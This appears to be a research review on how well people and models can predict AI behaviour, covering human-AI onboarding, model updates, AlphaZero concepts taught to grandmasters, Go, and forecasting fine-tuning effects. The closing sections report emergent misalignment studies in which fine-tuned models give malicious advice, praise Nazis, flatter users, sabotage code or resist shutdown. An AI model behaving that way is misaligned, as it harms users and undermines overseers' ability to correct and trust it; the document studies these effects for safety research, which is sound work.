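| After onboarding, with recommendations on the screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations on the screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), enough for people with the AI to do better than either alone. On exam questions, onboarding had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that people alone were right only 53% of the time, and knowing that GPT-3.5 is weak in a subject doesn't help much if the person is even weaker in it.

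It's unclear how much the written rules contributed. Another group of people had simpler onboarding, with examples and feedback but no written rules, and scored 80.4% on traffic lights. Mozannar and colleagues found this was not significantly better than no onboarding. But the two kinds of onboarding differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the simpler version may work almost as well. The simpler version also used groups of cases found by a different search method, which may explain some of the difference.

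### Five days with a music recommender, six weeks with a door display

These experiments all lasted about an hour or less. People who use a system for longer have more chances to correct their understanding of it, but two older studies suggest that they don't always do so.

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people a program that chose songs for a personal radio station. Everyone learned how to use it. Half spent another 15 minutes learning how it worked, including how it used the words people write about artists to decide which artists are similar. People then used it at home over five days, for at least two hours in total.

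The researchers tested understanding with six questions about which action would produce a desired change in the music. Each correct answer added 1 to 4 points, depending on the participant's confidence, and each wrong answer subtracted 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to 24. The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on both the first and fifth days. Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, so the extra 15 minutes of tutorial apparently taught people more than days of use did.

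Individuals' scores did change, however, and Kulesza and colleagues found that people whose scores rose most were more likely to get the program to play music they liked. Better understanding may have helped them adjust the program, or they may have learned more because they put more effort into adjusting it.

*How it Works*, a 2007 field study by Tullio, Dey and colleagues, followed eight office workers for six weeks. Screens beside their managers' doors showed, on a scale from red to green, whether it was a good time to interrupt. A statistical model produced the color from signals such as typing and the sound of talking in the room. The researchers kept the model fixed during the study, which made it easier to compare the workers' ideas about the system with how it really worked.

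In interviews about a week apart, the workers explained how they thought the system worked. At first they listed many signals it didn't use, such as cameras, but they later dropped several of these. They named about two correct signals both at the beginning and at the end, so they became more accurate mainly by discarding wrong ideas. Sometimes they also discarded a correct idea, as when one woman decided that the system couldn't hear because the display hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

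Their ideas about how the system combined the signals hardly changed. Two people thought it followed a list of yes-or-no rules, and two thought it recognized activities and ranked them by importance. Three thought it compared current activity with an average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth person believed throughout that the manager was setting the color by hand. When the display was red but the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had finished a task and forgotten to press the key.

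Four of the workers also saw up to three signals that had contributed most to the current color, but this had little effect. In interviews, they rarely mentioned any signal, except sound, that they had learned about from the screen the week before. The person who thought the manager chose the color manually believed the signals were there to justify that choice. Tullio and colleagues suggest that information about single signals was too detailed to make anyone rethink their overall idea of how the system worked.

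The study was small and measured what people said about the system, which can differ from how well they predict it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, many of the people who predicted the class of jagged curves well couldn't describe the rule. Still, the result suggests a limit on learning from ordinary use. An explanation like "the manager forgot" can account for almost any error, so seeing more errors won't necessarily lead people to a better explanation.

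### When an update breaks what people have learned

What people learn about a system also loses value when the system changes. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues, who also showed that people cope better with simple error patterns, defined the compatibility of an update as

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right.

Compatibility is 100% if the new model makes no mistakes that the old one didn't make. The measure differs from accuracy because a model can correct many old errors and still introduce new ones. Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

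| | Old model right | Old model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| New model wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The new model is right on 90 cases and the old one on 80. Its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%.

Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user has learned exactly where it fails. They accept its 80 correct answers and solve the other 20 questions correctly themselves, so all 100 results are right. An update then raises the model's accuracy to 90%, but the user keeps the same habits. They now accept eight wrong answers and needlessly solve 18 questions that the model would have answered correctly, so only 92 of the final results are right.

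The accuracy of the user's predictions falls even more. The user still expects the AI to succeed on the 80 cases and fail on the 20, which is now correct for only 72 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, or 74 in total. Someone who knew nothing about the AI and always predicted success would be right on 90.

The user can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether an update has introduced new errors. If the old model is right on 80% of cases and the new one on 90%, both must be right on at least 70%, so compatibility, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right, could be anywhere from 87.5% (70/80) to 100%. The user may also be slow to notice the new errors, because they occur in cases the user had learned to stop checking.

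Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with people who repeatedly decided whether to accept a simulated classifier's recommendation. Partway through, a more accurate classifier replaced the first. People's results improved if the new classifier was still right where the old one had been right, but got worse, despite its higher accuracy, if it made errors where the old one had been reliable.

The researchers also found that ordinary retraining doesn't produce compatible updates. They checked this with models that predict credit risk, deaths in hospital and whether offenders will commit another crime. Their remedy is to add a penalty during training:

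total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the examples that the old model got right.

A larger λ pushes the new model harder to avoid new errors, which usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. The remedy works when a developer updates its own model, but it doesn't help someone who switches to a competitor's.

### How much do different models' errors overlap?

Knowledge of one language model is more likely to apply to another if they fail on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and wrong answers are spread evenly, two wrong models would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but larger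 and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Poché and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since some of their simulators matched many of another model's errors without having seen any of its answers.

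Some of the overlap in models' errors may be less useful than it looks. If a test's official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Knowing about these questions wouldn't help anyone predict real mistakes.

The amount of overlap needed is also larger than one might think. Suppose that model A is right on 80% of questions and model B on 85%, and that someone knows exactly which ones A misses. They predict that B will miss the same ones. If both models miss a share s of all the questions, the prediction is right with probability

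(0.65 + s) + s = 0.65 + 2s.

The term in brackets is the share that both get right. If A's and B's errors are unrelated, s is 3% and the person scores 71%. If A also misses everything that B misses, s is 15% and the score is 95%. But anyone can score 85% by always predicting that B will be right. The person beats that only if s exceeds 10%, so A must miss more than two-thirds of the questions that B misses.

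If A misses only half of the questions that B misses, the person's raw score is 80%, lower than if they always predicted that B would be right. But they recognize 50% of B's failures and about 85% of its successes, so they would score 68% on a balanced test, compared with 50% for always predicting success. Perfect knowledge of one model could therefore give real but limited help in predicting another. People's knowledge is far from perfect, so they would probably gain less.

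### Carrying expectations from one AI to another

A search found no published results from experiments that train people to predict one neural network and then test them on a different one. In the closest work, Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention informal studies in which skill at predicting one visual question-answering model carried over to another, but they give no numbers, and Bansal and colleagues tested people with an updated classifier. Li and Steyvers note that their own experiment did not explore transfer. A direct test would need a comparison group that had practiced the task without learning about any particular model, since general practice could also improve people's predictions. The results would also bear on whether people can use what they learn about a weaker model to predict a stronger one.

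There is better evidence that people carry over their general opinion of an AI from one task to the next, whether or not this is justified. In the experiment with three tasks, people whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The tasks had little in common, and the assistant's accuracy on one did not predict its accuracy on another.

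Part of this link could arise because some people give high numbers to everything. But the order of the tasks was random, and people's starting estimates also depended on the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task. This effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for people's final estimates for that task, as one would expect if experience affects the next task by changing people's opinion of the AI.

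Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because they think a perfectly rational person would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict. Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had set the accuracies separately. An assistant that is poor at one task is often poor at others, so some carryover was reasonable, even though the guess was wrong here.

This transfer is harder to justify when the systems are unrelated. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A person who reacts this way has transferred a level of trust, which doesn't help them predict which questions the next system will get wrong.

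## Chess grandmasters learning the concepts of AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of the world's strongest chess players could learn to find the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Someone forecasting a language model's answers to school mathematics can often work out the correct answer first, but here no human player can be sure which move is correct.

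AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network rates the possible moves in a position and estimates who is winning. The program then searches ahead through promising moves and replies before picking a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that players don't already have.

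### Finding a concept in the network

The researchers define a concept as a piece of knowledge that helps with a task, and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer. A direction is a list of weights v, one for each unit in the layer, so a concept can involve many units. If z is the list of the layer's activations for a chess position, the weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

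To find a direction, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero prefers with one it rejects:

1. They run the search from a position and take the preferred line, with the best move, the best reply and so on.
2. From the same search, they take a line that AlphaZero rated clearly worse.
3. They record the network's activations for the positions in both lines.
4. They look for weights that give the preferred line a higher score at every step t:

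v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the worse one. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the method reverses the inequality. Many directions would satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most units with a weight of zero. Adding worse lines that branch off a move or two later makes it less likely that v mixes several ideas.

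Schut and colleagues looked for difficult ideas in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, while those from human games covered 7,857. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar drift away from human ideas in another chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers encoded them with only 50–65% accuracy.

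### Which concepts can be taught?

Many of the directions fit only one position or describe something players already know. To find the useful ones, the researchers first tried to teach each concept to an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

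The next filter measured novelty by trying to rebuild v from patterns of activation in human games, and again from patterns in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero patterns

A concept passed if this number was positive no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This filter removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. The standard is relative, so a concept can pass even if human games describe it only slightly worse than AlphaZero's games do. It also doesn't account for ideas that players know but rarely get to use.

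To illustrate a surviving concept, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search on more positions and kept those where the preferred line scored higher on v than a worse line at every step. In one of these positions, most players would attack Black's exposed king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept only roughly, as piece maneuvers that span the board, because they think any label would oversimplify it. They used the positions and AlphaZero's solutions as the puzzles for the grandmasters.

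### Four players and about a hundred answers

The four grandmasters rank in the top 0.004% of rated players, and all hold or have held a world championship title. In the first test, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play. In the second test, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told players which puzzles belonged together. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all.

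The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players had two hours for each test and one hour for the learning phase. A right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but it also makes the scores depend partly on how the researchers judged the players' notes.

| Grandmaster | First test | Final test | Change (points) |
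|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.

All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if the lesson had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall. Treating the puzzles as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points for the overall gain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small for their results. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since players solve whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is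 much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

The experiment also had no group that took both tests without the lesson, or that studied solutions unrelated to the concepts. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions might teach a player simply to distrust the natural move. According to the preprint, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so they could have gained points by taking their stranger ideas more seriously. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. They had ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by training a copy on random positions, and some grandmasters could have studied random positions as a control.

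### A pawn on h6

In one puzzle from the first test, the grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the center. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, two squares further along the same diagonal, where a pawn can attack it. Black pushes that pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

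A few moves later, AlphaZero lets Black capture its queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six together, so the trade is bad by that count. White gets no immediate attack in return and goes on developing pieces. But the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and White is better. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

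Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Their combination surprised the grandmaster, who called it useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

### Understanding AlphaZero or playing better chess

The players were looking for the best move, and AlphaZero's move is usually close to it. Someone who got better at chess would therefore score higher without learning anything specific to AlphaZero. Chess analysts often judge play by how close it is to a strong program's, and *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* proposes using this measure to break ties.

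A test set on which a network is nearly always right has the same problem. A better test of whether people can predict AlphaZero would use positions where it makes a mistake, or where an equally strong program chooses a different move. People would then have to rely on knowledge of AlphaZero's habits rather than general skill at chess.

In one of the preprint's examples, AlphaZero reached a draw with a move that a grandmaster called "practically" wrong. AlphaZero's training rewards the best result against strong play, while people also choose moves that will trouble an opponent who is tired or short of time. A player could learn to predict AlphaZero's move here and still have good reasons not to play it.

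Schut and colleagues aimed to improve chess play. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) concludes more broadly that the concepts were "alien, but learnable", and argues that people need new words for such ideas. "Alien" seems too strong, since the grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions. Their improvement fits "learnable", but without a control group we can't tell whether they learned these particular concepts.

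*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a test that would come closer to measuring prediction. A model would teach a person a concept through conversation, with examples and quizzes, and the person would then predict the concept's value in new positions. Their score would depend on recognizing the concept rather than on finding a good move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their actions in English, so this kind of conversation is becoming practical. A search found no published experiment that tried this test with people.

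### What happened to professional Go

The game of Go offers far more data, though no experiment. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with moves that astonished professionals. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they calculated

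gap = win probability after the program's move − win probability after the human's move,

using estimates from Leela Zero, an open-source program. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points.

The gap barely changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see only AlphaGo's moves. It fell clearly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became public and players could see its win estimates and planned replies to any move they tried. Professionals who couldn't use the programs because of military service didn't improve.

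Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the programs' reasoning as well as their moves. But players could also use the public programs to test as many positions as they liked, so practice with feedback could explain the improvement too. Players in the military probably had less time for Go, which makes them an imperfect comparison group.

Nearly all the improvement came in the first 50 moves of a game, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140. Opening positions recur from game to game, so players can memorize good replies, while positions in the middle of a game are mostly new. A smaller gap could also come from copying a program's moves rather than learning from it. When a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in a 2020 match, her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. The grandmasters' final test used positions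 they hadn't studied, so in that respect it is better evidence of general learning.

There are signs that Go players did more than memorize. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and finds that both the quality and the novelty of play rose after superhuman Go programs appeared. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have left more of the board unsettled in this way, close to what Leela Zero does. However, the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Professionals also make more errors as the unsettled fights accumulate. *Opening strategies in the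 game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that even in the openings, the burst of change that peaked in 2018 was brief and modest by historical standards.

There was no comparable jump in chess. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over about four decades, but no significant effect from the neural-network programs of the late 2010s. Players had already trained with very strong conventional programs for about 20 years, so they may have had less to learn from the new ones. Studying AlphaZero's solutions for a few hours might help someone find its moves in a puzzle without changing how they play in tournaments.

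### Why a language model is harder to learn

A chess position usually allows a few dozen legal moves, and a player trying to predict AlphaZero's move already knows them all. A language model, however, can answer an open question in countless ways, and rewording the question may change the answer.

Players also know that AlphaZero is trained to win. They can rule out most moves by judging how each one affects White's chances, although anyone who could always find AlphaZero's move this way would play as well as it does. Knowing a language model's objective helps much less, because its developers train it to imitate text and then to meet several other standards, which can favor different answers to the same question.

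When AlphaZero's move looks wrong, a grandmaster can play through the continuation and see why the pawn on h6 matters. The continuation comes from the same search that selected the move, so it is connected to the choice. A language model's explanation may have no such connection. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people could hardly tell which sentences of a model's reasoning affected what came next.

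The grandmasters also had many years of practice at seeing what matters in a position. This may be why some of them learned the concepts from a few examples of each, while many people in Baer and colleagues' study never worked out what to look for in an unlabeled curve, even with the right part highlighted. Someone learning to predict a language model may know the subject of a question very well, but that expertise doesn't cover how the model gets from the question to an answer.

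## Can experts or models predict what fine-tuning will do?

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, which changes its parameters and therefore its answers. A developer who wants to predict the result can't learn from examples of the new model's behavior, as people could in most of the experiments so far, because that model doesn't exist yet. The training examples show what the model will probably do with similar inputs, but training on them can also change how it answers questions that seem unrelated to them.

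### An accidental discovery

Betley, Tan and colleagues found the best-known case by chance while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". On subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or praised Nazis. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior caused by training on narrowly harmful data.

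The effect disappeared when the team replaced the flawed code with secure code. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same with or without that request, so someone who read only the code could not have predicted both results.

Evans, one of the researchers, offers a partial explanation in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A chatbot is a language model playing the part of an assistant. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code changes the assistant's character, and a generally malicious assistant may fit the text about people that the model was trained on better than one that is malicious only when writing Python. Soligo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than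 narrow misalignment. Evans says he knows of no theory that predicted the effect before his team found it.

### What the experts expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers who didn't know the result. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* (2025), the respondents rated how surprising they would find various experimental results, and they found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostile statements about humanity. Evans calls it "a little survey", so it reflects a small group's expectations.

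A rating of surprise is also weaker evidence than a forecast. Even a well-calibrated expert should be surprised when something they gave a 10% chance happens. The team ran the survey because they had found something odd, so, like the trick questions in Carlini's GPT-4 game, the survey probably makes people look worse at predicting than they are. It is good evidence that specialists did not expect this effect, but not of how well they predict fine-tuning in general.

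### Was it obvious all along?

Many people said afterward that they would have expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog essay, quotes one who thought that a model trained to undermine people's interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans replied by pointing to the survey, whose main strength is that respondents gave their ratings before they could know the answer.

*Nature* published the research in 2026 as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and its referees also disagreed about whether the finding was surprising. One called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humanity "very surprising". Another first described the finding as original but narrow, then argued in a second report that it wasn't surprising. Earlier research had found a single direction in language models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests,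 so a narrow dataset could plausibly switch off refusal everywhere.

Betley and colleagues replied that refusal is a separate issue. Their insecure-code model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while a comparison model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved quite differently. The reply is convincing on this point, because knowing about the refusal direction would have led someone to predict the comparison model's behavior but not the insecure-code model's.

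Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make a stronger case that the effect is predictable. They record a model's activations before fine-tuning, average them over the training prompts to get a center c, and measure how far a new prompt x lies from it:

distance = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for the new prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Prompts closer to the training data got more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

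But this shows that a measurement inside the network can predict the effect, not that a person could. The measurement also predicts only where a model will misbehave worst once a dataset has made it misaligned. The researchers reported the layer with the best correlation and chose prompts that could plausibly receive an evil answer. They also tried other layers and prompts from all subjects, but to check how far the pattern held rather than to make a forecast.

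### How fragile is the effect?

Another objection is that there may be little to predict. The skeptical referee noted that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a repeat of the GPT-4o experiment in which the model, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, answered that it would make kindness mandatory.

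Later work found much larger effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for a similar model trained on insecure code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. So the effect is real, though one commenter on the Turner paper objected that going from bad advice on one topic to bad advice on another is not very "broad".

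The amount of misalignment depends on details that a person might not think to check. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes how differences in response length misled the researchers themselves. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent cure came from these differences. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

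The measurements are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate of misalignment depends on who or what judges the answers, the cutoff and the choice of questions, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. Two models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in very different ways. A forecaster therefore needs to know exactly which behavior counts and how much of it.

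### Five thousand forecasting questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a standardized test of predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure mode clearly more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

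Ten of the datasets each contain examples of one kind of bad behavior in one subject. In one, an assistant flatters people who have flawed business plans, and in another it gives deliberately poor help with code. Six contain ordinary, accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy. The other 16 datasets come from two real collections of training data, and most of these 16 have 10% to 50% bad examples mixed in.

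To find out what happened, the researchers asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. One of the four options in each question was misaligned. A failure mode counted as having emerged if the model chose misaligned options more often than before, consistently enough across questions to be statistically significant, and if the average increase was also larger than

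μ + Kσ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after training on the six harmless datasets, and K is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the threshold is set. If harmless training raises the rate by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2, the threshold is an increase of 1 point.

The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which had been used for the training questions. This matches the situation of a developer who has results for older models and needs a forecast for a stronger one. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions (22%).

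The main score is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Vafa and colleagues used. Pairing each of the 95 cases where the failure mode emerged with each of the 331 where it didn't gives 31,445 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs that a forecaster ranks in the right order, counting ties as half, so a forecaster who gets 25,000 right scores about 0.80. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
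|---|---|
| Each model forecasting its own fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| How often each failure mode emerged before, and nothing else | 0.71 |
| Three frontier models, also shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.79 |
| The four signals, combined by a formula | 0.80 |

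The frontier models received 100 of the training examples, a definition of the failure mode with sample questions, and a description of the model being fine-tuned, including its rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, still made worse predictions than a list of 16 past frequencies.

Forecasters did much better when they saw how training on the same dataset had changed weaker models, and most of the gain came from the first such result. So one model's response to training helps predict how stronger models will respond, at least when forecasters get it as a table of outcomes.

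### Four signals and a weighted sum

The best forecaster breaks the problem into four numbers that are available before fine-tuning:

- α, the base rate, is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- γ is how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward this particular failure mode.
- B is the highest γ that the dataset receives for any failure mode, so it measures the strongest push toward misbehavior of any kind.
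- b is how often the model already chooses the misaligned option.

To get γ and B, one language model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report. A second reads the report and some examples, then scores the dataset for each failure mode. A logistic regression combines the four signals into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

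Each signal is measured in standard deviations above or below its average, so p is 12% if all four are average. B and γ nearly always rise together. If both are one standard deviation above average, p is 48%, and if α is too, p is 71%. The weight on γ is negative because γ and B carry almost the same information, not because a targeted dataset is safer. The forecaster predicts equally well without γ.

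AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so Chen, Lee and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the failure mode emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206. That is worse than the 0.173 it would have scored by forecasting 22%, the overall rate at which the failure mode emerged, for every case.

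### Why the simple formula held up on stronger models

The researchers also tried more flexible ways to combine the signals, including neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. On new datasets but familiar, weaker models, some of these reached an AUROC of 0.95, versus 0.92 for logistic regression. On the stronger models, logistic regression did better, scoring 0.79 versus 0.74 to 0.77 for the flexible methods.

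A flexible method can learn a separate rule for each combination of values, including rules that hold only for the 12 models it has seen. Logistic regression adjusts only five numbers, so it can learn only that a signal raises or lowers the risk by a steady amount. Such a trend is more likely than those rules to hold beyond the range of the training data. However, the gap between the methods' scores is small relative to the standard error of logistic regression's score, which is about 0.03.

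The formula may succeed without predicting much about individual models. Three of its four signals don't depend on the model being forecast, and the fourth has little influence, so it gives almost the same answer for a weak model and a strong one. This works as long as both react to a dataset in much the same way. Chen, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the formula mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. In their training data, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from how particular models reacted to particular datasets, and the formula captures very little of that.

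### What the benchmark leaves out

No people took part as forecasters. The paper cites earlier work in which language models matched or beat humans at similar forecasting tasks, but we can't tell from that how people would do on this one. The frontier models' low scores don't show that people would fail either, because language models were poor stand-ins for human predictors in Hong and Roth's experiment.

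The multiple-choice questions are also a substitute for real behavior, so a forecast can be right about them and still be of little use for predicting how a model behaves in a long conversation. To see how much this matters, the researchers used the forecasting signals to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, an ordinary collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples picked fewer misaligned options than models trained on all of them. But in 1,500 simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, a judge rated the two versions at 2.91 and 2.95 on a ten-point scale of concern, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

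All the test models ran without extended reasoning, and several, such as GPT-4.1, were well behind the frontier by September 2026. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the researchers did not test forecasts of reinforcement learning.

### Can a model predict itself?

A model might predict the effects of its own fine-tuning better than outsiders can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that models have self-knowledge. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, although both had learned from the same kind of information. This advantage appeared on simple tasks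 but not on more complex ones.

In AlignmentForecastBench, models' forecasts of how their own fine-tuning would change them had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models showed no useful insight into themselves when asked, but the result doesn't show that they are systematically wrong, because the standard error of a guesser's score would be about 0.03 if the 426 questions were independent.

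The two findings are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while the benchmark's models only received a prompt. The tasks also differ. A model predicting its current behavior might in effect work out its answer and report on it, but to predict its answer after fine-tuning, it would have to know how the training will change it. The models forecasting themselves were also weaker than the frontier models in the comparison, so they may have been worse forecasters in general.

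### What people might learn to do

These results suggest that an overall feel for a model may be the wrong thing to teach. Base rates are easier, because anyone can consult a list of how often each of 16 failure modes has emerged. On this test, the list alone ranked the cases better than any frontier model that relied on its general impression. However, the list gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so its AUROC for comparing datasets is exactly 0.50. A developer choosing between datasets still needs someone to read them.

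Breaking the problem into parts also makes a dataset easier to interpret. Without a method, a person might look for a link in subject matter and ask why flattery about business plans would make a model resist shutdown. To estimate the signal B, they only have to judge the worst behavior the dataset teaches and how consistently it teaches it. Across datasets, B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. Survey respondents were most surprised by the results least obviously connected to code, where looking for a link in subject matter would mislead people most.

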